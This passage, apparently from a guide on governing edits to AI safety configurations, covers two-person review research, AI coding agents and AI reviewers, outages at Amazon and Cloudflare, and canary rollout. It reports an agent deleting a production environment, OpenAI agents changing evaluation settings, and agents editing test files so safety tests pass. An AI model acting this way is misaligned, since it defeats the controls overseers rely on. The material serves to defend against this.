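Individual accountability seems to help. In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team to be assessed, each cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners found no more failures than one person did. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, each worked about as hard as someone working alone, and the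 pair did better than one person.

### Code review

Studies of software review cover work much closer to a configuration change, but they measure the benefits of review less directly. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues of three software projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. The study compared defects found after release with review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part). Code with low coverage or low participation tended to have more of these defects.

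*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well. Files that later proved defective had also received faster reviews from fewer people.

All of these are correlations. A team in a hurry may skimp on review, testing and design at once, and defects that better testing or design would have prevented then get blamed on the lack of review. Whether review itself improves software was still uncertain enough in 2020 that *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* set out to repeat an influential earlier study.

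Companies use code review for more than catching faults. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern code review*, interviewed 12 people at Google, surveyed 44 and analyzed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. They found that catching bugs mattered to Google but was not the main purpose of review. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, classified hundreds of review comments at Microsoft. People there gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews had less to do with defects than they expected. A company therefore can't cite its long-standing habit of code review as proof that its reviewers would notice a dangerous threshold, although neither result means that review fails to catch faults.

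### When the author is dishonest

A nurse who misreads a label wants the second nurse to catch the mistake, but an employee taking a bribe wants to avoid detection and may try to bring the second person into the scheme. Economists have tested this in laboratory games about the four-eyes principle, a common name for requiring two people to make a decision together.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a game with real money, in which one player could bribe an official:

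1. The briber sends the official between 0 and 12 units, which the experimenter triples.
2. The official accepts or rejects the money.
3. An official who accepts can return the favor, which earns the briber 16 units and costs the official 4. It also takes 24 units from other participants or from a donation to charity.

In some sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The honest option took effect if they had not agreed by then, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

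With one official, 25% of possible deals ended corruptly. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed to a deal about 6% of the time. The actual figure was 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it.

The veto did little because reluctant officials rarely held out. When two officials disagreed at first about returning the favor, 73% of the disputes ended in a corrupt deal if they had received full bribes, and 53% did if the bribes were split. More than half of the 132 statements in the officials' messages argued for strategies to earn more from the briber, such as cooperating now to keep the money coming, while only about 12% mentioned the harm to others. Pairs also tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones more than individuals did, which taught the briber to pay more.

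The game's conditions favored corruption. The same people played together for ten rounds, both officials profited from every deal, and nobody risked prison or dismissal, although the cost of 4 units was partly meant to represent the risk of punishment. Most importantly, the experimenter supplied the accomplice, whereas a real employee who wants a filter weakened has to approach a colleague who may report them.

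*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found a different pattern when it applied the four-eyes principle to the people offering the bribe. The principle made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. These two laboratory games can't establish which result is typical, but they show that adding a person can either increase or reduce dishonesty.

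For AI safety settings, the Munich result applies most closely to two members of a product team who will both earn a bonus if a filter blocks fewer requests. Either can refuse the change, but both gain from agreeing to it, and they will have to keep working together. The result applies much less to a reviewer from another department who gains nothing from the change and has no ongoing relationship with its author.

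### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) names three mechanisms behind the argument: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

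A common-mode error defeats several safeguards at once. For example, every reviewer of a threshold change might rely on the same set of test requests. If 10% of faults involve requests outside that set, reviewers who check only the set can catch at most 90% of faults. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of the remaining faults would catch 82% of all faults. A tenth reviewer would add almost nothing, but a second set of tests could raise the 90% limit.

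Social shirking is the loafing that the nurses and the monitoring teams showed. Overcompensation means taking more risks because you feel protected. For example, a product team might propose looser thresholds than it otherwise would because it assumes the safety team will stop anything dangerous. More bad edits would then reach the reviewers, and users could end up worse off even if the catch rate is good. If reviewers catch 76% of bad edits instead of 70%, the benefit disappears once the team proposes 25% more bad edits.

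More reviewers can also mean more potential accomplices. Suppose 1% of employees would approve a harmful edit for money. The chance that at least one approver is corrupt is about 5% in a group of 5 and about 39% in a group of 50. Requiring another person's approval for every edit makes it harder for a dishonest author to get a harmful edit through, but adding names to the list of people who can give a single required approval makes it easier, because the author has more people to try.

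Sagan's critics and followers mostly argue from theory. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards shouldn't be treated like spare machine parts that don't affect one another, and extends the point to almost any safety-critical staffing decision. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considers redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security and prefers to start by assessing the risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's hypotheses. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows mathematically that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable if people rely on one another's effort. These models show that extra guards can backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often real organizations meet those assumptions. A company that goes from one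 person to two is also in a different position from one that goes from twenty guards to thirty.

### What carries over to safety settings

Among accidents, the hospital evidence applies best to slips, such as an engineer typing 0.70 into the line for weapons instead of the line for hateful jokes. Safety reviewers may do better than nurses because they have fewer checks to make and more time for each. In Westbrook's hospital study, a second check took about six minutes, and nurses had to fit it in among constant other work. The safety reviewers' advantage shrinks if they have more edits to check, as may happen when AI writes more of them.

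Other differences make the nurses' check easier. A nurse can compare a syringe with a written order that gives the right dose. A reviewer has no such order for a threshold and, however carefully they read the edit, must still judge whether fewer false alarms justify 1,000 more missed requests a day.

The studies point to some inexpensive improvements. The reviewer can choose or run some tests before reading the author's explanation, so that the explanation influences the check less. The company can tell each reviewer how many faults they caught, instead of praising or blaming the team. It can also reserve mandatory review for edits where a mistake would be serious, so that reviewers don't start treating approval as a formality.

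A dishonest author's own check catches nothing, so the reviewer is the only barrier, and must find a fault that the author has deliberately disguised. Suppose the reviewer still catches 70% of such edits. If rejection has no consequences, an author who submits three has a 66% chance of getting at least one through. If the first rejection leads to an investigation that stops further attempts, the chance stays at 30%. A company that treats every rejected edit as an innocent mistake therefore gives up much of the protection that review could provide.

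Two-person review also forces a wrongdoer to deceive or recruit a colleague, which may deter an employee who fears exposure even if the reviewer catches few honest mistakes. None of the hospital or software studies measured this benefit, so their disappointing results are not a reason to let one person weaken a safety filter alone.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares one reviewer with two on changes to AI safety configuration. A company could run one fairly easily by planting known faults in proposed edits, assigning each edit at random to one or two reviewers, and blocking the planted faults from deployment whatever the reviewers decide. About 50 planted faults under each arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish a pair that catches 91% from a single reviewer who catches 70%. Distinguishing 76% from 70% would take about 850 under each.

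## Changes written or reviewed by AI systems

An AI coding agent can write an edit that raises a threshold, run the tests and open the pull request, and another AI tool can review it. Companies designed two-person review for human authors and reviewers. When an AI system does either job, it is less clear how many people have agreed to the edit.

### Who counts as the author

Suppose Alice, a product engineer, asks an agent to reduce false alarms in the biology filter, and the agent proposes raising the filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. Alice didn't choose the number, but she isn't independent enough to review the change because she requested it, wrote the agent's instructions, and benefits if it goes through. If her approval counted, she could put the change into service alone.

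A developer who asks GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to create a pull request can approve it, but according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that approval doesn't count toward the required number. Someone else must approve it too. Some open-source projects hold the human contributor responsible for changes written with AI. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* quotes Fedora's policy that the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". The Linux kernel project bars agents from adding the line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, because only humans can legally certify this.

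SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so Alice and a colleague, Bob, must both agree to the edit. If an agent starts work on a schedule and nobody asked for the change, two people still have to review it.

Alice may agree to an AI-written edit without checking it, though. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. Although 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it. If Alice skips that check, Bob may be the only person who has read the edit.

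Bob, the reviewer, can also lose his independence. GitHub lets a reviewer request changes by mentioning Copilot in a comment. If Bob tells the agent to use 0.80 instead and then approves the result, he has approved his own change, and Alice may never have seen it. Someone else should review the new value.

SLSA does allow one exception to two-person review. A company may permanently exempt a "trusted robot," such as a bot that moves code between repositories. The company must authorize the robot for explicitly defined contexts, and no one person may be able to influence its identity or code. A coding agent could meet these conditions and still defeat their purpose, because one engineer's instructions largely determine what the agent writes. The exemption suits a bot with one predictable job better than an agent that edits safety settings on request.

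GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward a pull request's required approvals. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. With the feature on, an engineer in a repository that requires one approval could merge their own edit with Copilot's approval, without another human seeing it. A company that wants two people to agree on its safety settings should leave those files off the list of paths Copilot can approve, and require review for any change to that list.

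### Amazon's outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let an agent called Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

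Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

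These accounts of the December outage are compatible, because a role can give an agent too much power and the agent can then use that power badly. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, which is also a reason to require a second person's approval. The safeguards Amazon added included "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that some engineers could previously reach live systems without a colleague's approval.

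In March, after Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours, the Financial Times reported that the company had a new rule for AI-assisted changes (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). According to a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any such changes. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Amazon denied this. Amazon later said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

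NDTV, citing Business Insider, then reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If this rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon could accurately say it had not singled out AI users. That would not explain Treadwell's note, unless Amazon had changed its plans.

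For safety settings, a review rule based on what a change affects is better than one based on whether AI helped make it. Engineers may not disclose AI help, and labeling changes as AI-assisted is of little use to reviewers once AI helps with nearly all of them. AI help is also hard to define. In one incident, an engineer followed an AI's advice, which was based on an outdated wiki, but did not deploy AI-written code, so a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied.

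### AI as the reviewer

Human and automated reviews missed a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. While investigating it, Anthropic ran its AI review tool on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the repositories needed to understand the change, but Opus 4.6 did not.

This is only one bug, and the engineers already knew it was there. Anthropic didn't report how often the tool raises false alarms, so the result doesn't show how useful it is in daily work. But it suggests that a company could use each new model to recheck safety edits the company has already approved. Access to several repositories matters for these edits too, because a company may store its thresholds and its system prompt in different ones.

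*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM code review on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, then a reviewer read it without running it and submitted a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
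| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

A different model is not automatically a better reviewer. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed 3 and broke 3. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Self-review can still help, since GPT-5.5 improved its own work.

Part of the damage came from the setup, in which the reviewer always had to submit a program and could replace a working one. An AI reviewer of safety settings should only approve, refuse or comment. If it rewrites the edit, it becomes an author, and the new version needs another review.

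AI reviewers can also object too often. Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), found that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticize correct code, or to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. Engineers who see many baseless objections may start to ignore valid ones.

### Why copies of one model share blind spots

A model that never learned a rule in training may break it when writing a change and miss the violation when reviewing that change. Reviewing in a new conversation hides the author's reasoning from the reviewer but doesn't supply the missing knowledge, so a second review by the same model adds almost nothing for errors of this kind.

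*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model, using 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In the main comparison, one review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session found 56 errors. Adding another review by that model brought the total to 64, while adding one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 brought it to 85. Of the 94 errors the first review missed, the second also missed about 91% when done by the same model and 69% when done by GPT-5.4.

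GPT-5.4 may have added more only because it was better at the task. It found 64 errors in one review, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. Song also used software to match findings to the planted errors and did not check its accuracy by hand. Even the mixed pair missed more of the same errors than chance would predict, since two reviewers with unrelated misses would have found about 96.

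Newer models will probably catch more errors than these did, but they may not become more independent of one another. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors.

Models from different companies can miss the same errors too. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted five bugs that violated specialist rules and had four AI reviewers each check every bug five times. All four missed a medical coding violation every time. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught it in all five attempts, while all five of Claude's reviews stated that the swapped figures were correct. Automated tests based on the rules caught all five bugs, though they had an unfair advantage because they targeted those bugs.

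A company's private policy on which virology questions to block may not be in any model's training data, so the company should give an AI reviewer the policy and separately test the configuration change on requests already known to be harmful. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has adopted the principle that the same AI should not both write and review code, and acknowledges that most development pipelines don't enforce it. The principle is sensible, but review by a second model doesn't replace testing the change.

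### More changes than people can read

Companies are turning to AI reviewers partly because AI writes so many changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labeling about 90% of them as AI-authored.

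| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review.

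He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the measures can miss defects and outages, and the study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI. These measures would be even less reassuring for safety settings, because developers revert only the problems they notice and users rarely report harmful answers.

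A company can reserve human attention for the edits that need it most. If a named specialist is automatically sent every change to a safety threshold, prompt or exemption, those edits don't compete with hundreds of routine ones for attention. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and monitoring which code humans have stopped reviewing.

### Settings an agent should not be able to edit

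An agent should not be able to edit the settings that constrain it. These include its system prompt, the list of commands it may run, the filters on its output, the tests used to judge its work and the rules about who must approve that work. A control does little to restrain anyone who can change it, whether that is an agent or a platform administrator who can exempt a file from review.

An agent with no hostile goal may still weaken a safety test because the test blocks its task. OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026, so the risk is not hypothetical. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that a model with authorized access fits the usual definition of an insider, which also covers unintentional harm. However, most existing rules on insiders refer only to people.

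To separate duties, a company should first give each AI agent its own account. An agent that uses an employee's account has all of that employee's permissions, and nobody can tell from the log which of them took an action. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports one practitioner's advice that an agent should have read-only access by default. If it writes code, it may open a pull request, but it should not approve that request, deploy anything or change the automated build and release process.

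Automated testing needs particular care because its instructions are often in the same repository as the code. An agent could make a failing safety test pass by editing the file that runs it. GitHub warns reviewers to watch for such edits. By default, its automated workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a human allows them, but administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A company can avoid relying on that setting by storing its safety tests in a repository that the agent can't write to.

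It can be hard to decide which settings constrain a particular agent. A coding agent might edit the output filter for a public chatbot that runs on the same model. The filter doesn't apply to the coding agent's own work, but because the two systems share a model, they probably miss the same problems. A cautious company would treat them as one system and keep the agent away from both sets of controls.

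People must enter these edits themselves, even at a company where AI writes most of the code, but this should add little work, since many safety edits change only a number or a sentence. An agent can still suggest wording for an engineer to submit and a safety specialist to review. A company could also let an automated monitor tighten a threshold during an attack, provided that only people can loosen it.

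## Approval boards, configuration as code and staged rollout

To approve an engineer's edit, a company can have a committee discuss it, have a colleague review it, or have software test it and try it on a small share of traffic. Large companies usually combine these methods, and the combination determines whether a new threshold waits weeks for a committee meeting or ten minutes for an automated test.

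### Change advisory boards

A change advisory board is a group of managers and specialists, mostly from outside the team proposing a change, who assess and schedule it. Many organizations that use boards follow ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services, which sorts changes into three classes. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, standard changes are routine, low-risk and authorized in advance. Normal changes need assessment in proportion to their risk, and the board may advise on the larger ones. Emergency changes must happen as soon as possible, usually to resolve a major incident. The University of North Carolina's *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management* requires a senior IT leader to endorse each emergency change.

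A raised safety threshold could easily pass as a standard change, because the engineer edits one number in a familiar file.

Some of the best data on approval boards comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, which analyzed more than one million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019 (King, *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had not rejected any.

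A board that approves nearly every change may still be useful, since engineers may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But if it never refuses anything, outsiders have no evidence that it can. The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. That role has some value for safety settings, because someone who schedules every change might notice that one team plans to delete a system prompt line in the same week that another plans to raise a threshold.

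### What the DORA surveys found

DORA, a research program that surveys people who build and run software, has made the best-known case against boards. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that in its 2019 research, approval by a board or senior manager outside the team slowed delivery, with no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. Earlier surveys, from 2014 to 2017, had similar results. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book *Accelerate*, which found that teams needing outside approval released less often and recovered from failures more slowly, with no difference in how often their changes failed.

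DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when they go wrong. The survey data also supported this.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* draws on separate research, which found no correlation between sending every change to a board and availability or failure rates. Effective change management, however, had some of the strongest correlations with availability in the study. This is evidence against having boards review every change, but not against controlling changes.

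Surveys like these can't establish that boards fail to prevent faults. As Octopus Deploy notes, companies sometimes create a board because their releases keep failing. Suppose a board cuts a troubled company's failure rate from 20% to 15%, and companies without boards already had a rate of 15%. A survey would show no difference, although the board had prevented a quarter of the company's failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, but DORA measures performance largely by speed, so this partly repeats the finding that approval is slow.

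For AI safety, the larger problem is how companies define a failed change. They normally mean one that causes an outage or that staff have to fix or reverse, so if an engineer loosens a filter and nobody notices, the change counts as a success.

DORA recommends that a colleague approve each change within the team's normal tools, which also satisfies the rule that nobody approves their own work. It would reserve the board for coordination, process improvement, and decisions that trade business risk against speed. An AI company could similarly have its board set a limit, such as answering no more than 1% of the weapons requests in a test set, and have reviewers and automated tests check each edit against it. The reviewer of an edit to the weapons filter should still come from outside the product team, because DORA's surveys did not measure what happens when a whole team benefits from a looser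 filter.

### Configuration as code

Under configuration as code, a company keeps its settings in version-controlled files and reviews, tests and deploys them like software. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang and colleagues, 2015) is the classic description. Thousands of Facebook's engineers were making thousands of configuration changes a day. An edit to a safety threshold in a system like theirs would go through five steps:

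1. **Validation:** software checks the edit against fixed rules. It would reject a threshold of 7.0, and a company could add a rule that the weapons threshold may never exceed 0.50.
2. **Peer review:** a colleague examines the edit as strictly as if it were program code.
3. **Automated tests:** software tries the edit in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the service. Facebook did this for changes that affected its front-end products.
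4. **Canary release:** the edit goes to perhaps 20 servers, then to a cluster of thousands, while software compares them with servers on the old setting.
5. **Automatic reversal:** if a chosen measure gets worse by more than a set amount, the system restores the old setting.

The canary test took about ten minutes. The edit then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds, so the test accounted for nearly all the delay.

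*Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, from Continuous Delivery 2.0, summarizes the paper's data. Automated tools made 39% of all changes, and 16% of high-impact incidents over three months involved configuration. Some errors were mistakes such as typos, which validation and review can catch. Others appeared only under heavy load, so a canary is more likely than a sandbox to reveal them. In the rest, a correct setting exposed a bug in the code.

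Safety settings add a kind of error that these categories leave out. An engineer can enter the intended threshold and the software can apply it correctly, but the threshold itself can be a bad choice. Validation can catch this only if someone has already written down the limit to check against.

### When checks are too noisy

Canaries also stop good changes, because measurements from live traffic fluctuate. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, by an engineer at Meta, describes how the company dealt with this in AutoCanary. The tool identifies which services use a setting, runs each enrolled service's canary, and blocks the edit if any canary fails.

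If false alarms are independent, a safe edit's chance of passing every check is the product of its chances of passing each one. Meta's hypothetical example starts with three checks and then adds three more. The last column is calculated from Meta's figures, on the assumption that engineers try again after each failure.

| Checks | Chance that a safe edit passes | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
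| Original three | 86% | 1.2 |
| All six | 23% | 4.3 |
| Five, without the worst | 76% | 1.3 |

One bad check causes most of the rejections of safe edits. It must pass only about 30% of safe edits, because 76% times 30% is about 23%.

Engineers learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast episode, the software engineer Joe Romano described people who assume that a failed canary is noise and run it again. Retrying can defeat even a good check. If a canary catches a dangerous edit 90% of the time, an engineer who tries it four times has a 34% chance of getting it through. Meta now has software that compares repeated attempts and warns the engineer when the same failure recurs. In one case, an engineer kept retrying a setting that crashed everything it reached, and the software prevented a major outage. Facebook's 2015 paper described an earlier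 engineer who ignored a canary's rejection and caused crashes.

Meta finds noisy checks by regularly running each one on a change to a setting that no service uses. The change can't break anything, so every failure is a false alarm. AutoCanary then skips the checks that fail too often. The failure rate of individual canary runs fell by more than two-thirds, but there was one large incident that a skipped check might have caught.

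An AI company can measure its safety tests in the same way, by running them repeatedly on a configuration that nobody has changed. Skipping flaky tests is riskier here, though, because one of them may be the only test that covers weapons. The company can often make a flaky test more reliable by adding more requests. Suppose the product really answers 1% of harmful requests, and the test fails if it answers more than 2%. With 100 requests, the test wrongly fails about 8% of the time; with 1,000, less than 0.2%. The company should also count every run, so that nobody can retry until they get a lucky result.

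### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites, used to send many configuration changes everywhere at once, even though it released software gradually. Two outages in late 2025 led it to change how it releases configuration.

On November 18, Cloudflare engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a database. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used by its bot detector. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, which crashed. Rolling out the permissions slowly didn't prevent the crash, because the system rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent each version to the whole network. At first, good and bad versions alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing, and staff suspected an attack. Most traffic was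 flowing again after about three hours.

The December 5 outage began while Cloudflare engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that the company's firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. This looked less risky than the increase, and they did it through a system that reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that turning off the tool exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

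Cloudflare then decided to treat configuration like software. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange* (2026) describes a plan for staged releases with monitoring and automatic reversal, and for better emergency access. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on May 1, announced that the work was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages any kind of setting for gradual release, so teams no longer have to build their own methods. Cloudflare promises gradual release only "in most cases", so some settings can still go out instantly.

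Cloudflare also changed its servers to keep the last good version of a file when they receive one they can't read. If there is no good version, a service either "fails open", letting traffic through unchecked, or "fails closed", stopping it. The company chose to fail open for its bot detector because website owners would rather admit some bots than go offline. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons should fail closed, even though users would temporarily lose some legitimate answers.

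### Signals that would catch a safety regression

On Cloudflare's older software, pages kept loading during the November fault, but the bot detector gave every request a score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors, who could complain. If an edit made a safety classifier score every request as harmless, the classifier would block nothing, and few users would complain. Servers would not crash or slow down, so the edit would pass a canary that checked only errors, memory use and delays. A canary that measured user engagement, as in Facebook's example of comparing click-through rates, might even rate the edit as an improvement.

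The block rate, the refusal rate and the number of violations on a fixed test set would also be useful signals, though how well each works depends on the edit. In the invented service with 10 million requests a day, a 1% canary would send 100,000 requests a day to the new configuration.

The block rate is the share of requests that the filters stop. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 would cut blocks in the canary from about 46 an hour to 16, a drop that is easy to detect. Over ten minutes, the counts would be about 8 and 3, a difference that could be due to chance, so a canary as short as Facebook's would need more than 1% of traffic. The proposer wants fewer blocks in this case, so a lower rate alone doesn't mean the edit is faulty. The company can ask the proposer to predict the new rate and have the system reverse the edit if the actual rate is far lower.

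The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model itself declines. It can reveal a prompt edit that doesn't change the filters, but only if the effect is large. Suppose someone deletes the prompt line from the earlier example, which made the model decline 80% of the harmful requests that the filter misses. The canary would receive about 5 such requests a day, so the model would decline about 4 fewer. If it normally declines 500 other requests a day, random variation of about 22 either way would hide the change.

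A fixed test set would reveal the effect of deleting the line within minutes. The company sends the same 2,000 harmful requests through the old and new versions of the whole product, including its prompt and filters. Deleting the line would raise the number of requests answered from about 20 (1%) to 100 (5%). The company needs to add to the set regularly, because attackers invent new wordings, and engineers should not see all of it, or they may tune the filters to pass. A second set, made up of harmless requests, would show whether an edit blocks too much.

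A canary also exposes real people to the risk it measures. At the higher threshold, the filter would miss about 10 more harmful requests a day in the canary alone. The company can avoid this by first running the new setting in the background without letting it block requests, as Anthropic did with its newest classifiers. Across the service, the edit would allow about 71,000 requests a day that the filter now blocks, of which 1,000 are harmful. A safety specialist who read a random 500 of them would find about 7 harmful ones before any got through.

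Even a good canary can miss damage that builds up slowly. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a blog review of the paper with the same title, questioned whether Facebook's canaries would detect gradual errors such as memory leaks. A chatbot that slowly encourages a user's delusions might look normal for the first hour, so the company running it needs to keep measuring after the rollout is complete.

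### Sorting edits by risk

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers too little time for the dangerous ones. Meta's engineers said that AI had multiplied the number of changes passing through their systems, and Romano pointed out that incidents will multiply too if each change stays as risky as before.

For safety settings, the tiers should depend on how severe the possible harm is and on whether the edit tightens or loosens protection. A company might sort some sample edits like this:

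| Edit | Effect on protection | Approval before release | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in a message to blocked users | None | Any colleague | Ordinary canary |
| Lower the hateful jokes threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 | Tightens | None, but a colleague reviews it the next day | Short canary |
| Limit the length of replies in the system prompt | Unclear | A colleague, or a safety specialist if test results worsen | Full test set, then a one-day canary |
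| Raise the hateful jokes threshold to 0.70 | Loosens, milder harm | A reviewer outside the product team | Background run, then a one-day canary |
| Raise the weapons threshold to 0.55 | Loosens, severe harm | A safety specialist, within the board's limit | Background run, full test set, then a slow canary |
| Switch off the weapons filter | Loosens, severe harm | The board | None unless the board agrees |
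| Exempt one customer from a filter | Loosens for one account | A safety specialist | Expiry date and checks on that account |

The Cloudflare engineers misjudged which edit was harmless, and that is another reason to let software assign the tier. An edit that tightens three thresholds and loosens a fourth should go to the tier for loosening.

Tightening safety settings also carries risk. Both of Cloudflare's outages came from changes meant to improve security, and an overly strict filter could block someone asking what to do about an overdose. A canary of a few minutes would catch the worst of these mistakes without much delay. During an attack, the engineer may have to skip the canary because even a few minutes may be too long.

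Automatic reversal needs different rules for edits that tighten a filter and edits that loosen it. Suppose an engineer lowers a blocking threshold to stop a new jailbreak, and the block rate triples. A system that treats the jump as a fault would restore the old threshold and let the attack resume. After a tightening edit, a high block rate should instead alert a person, who can decide whether the extra blocks are justified.

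Undoing a temporary tightening loosens the filter. If that required full approval, engineers might hesitate to tighten a filter for fear of leaving customers blocked for days. The company can authorize in advance a return to the last approved value, on the condition that the attack is over and the product passes the fixed test set at that value.

Staged rollout works least well for exemptions. A company can't usefully exempt only 1% of a customer's requests, and exempting one account among millions barely changes the overall block rate. To see what an exemption allows, someone has to examine a sample of that customer's requests.

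## Privileged access and insider misuse of admin tools

Review and staged rollout give other people a chance to stop a bad edit. Someone with privileged access, meaning more permission than ordinary staff have to change or override production systems, may be able to skip both. For example, an engineer could use an internal admin tool to exempt a customer from a filter before anyone else sees the change. The harm that engineer can do depends on how the company grants privileged access and how soon it revokes it.

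### Granting access step by step

Suppose an engineer named Maya has to correct a customer's exemption, which her company stores in an admin tool instead of a reviewed file. Under privileged access management, the usual name for this set of controls, she would go through six steps:

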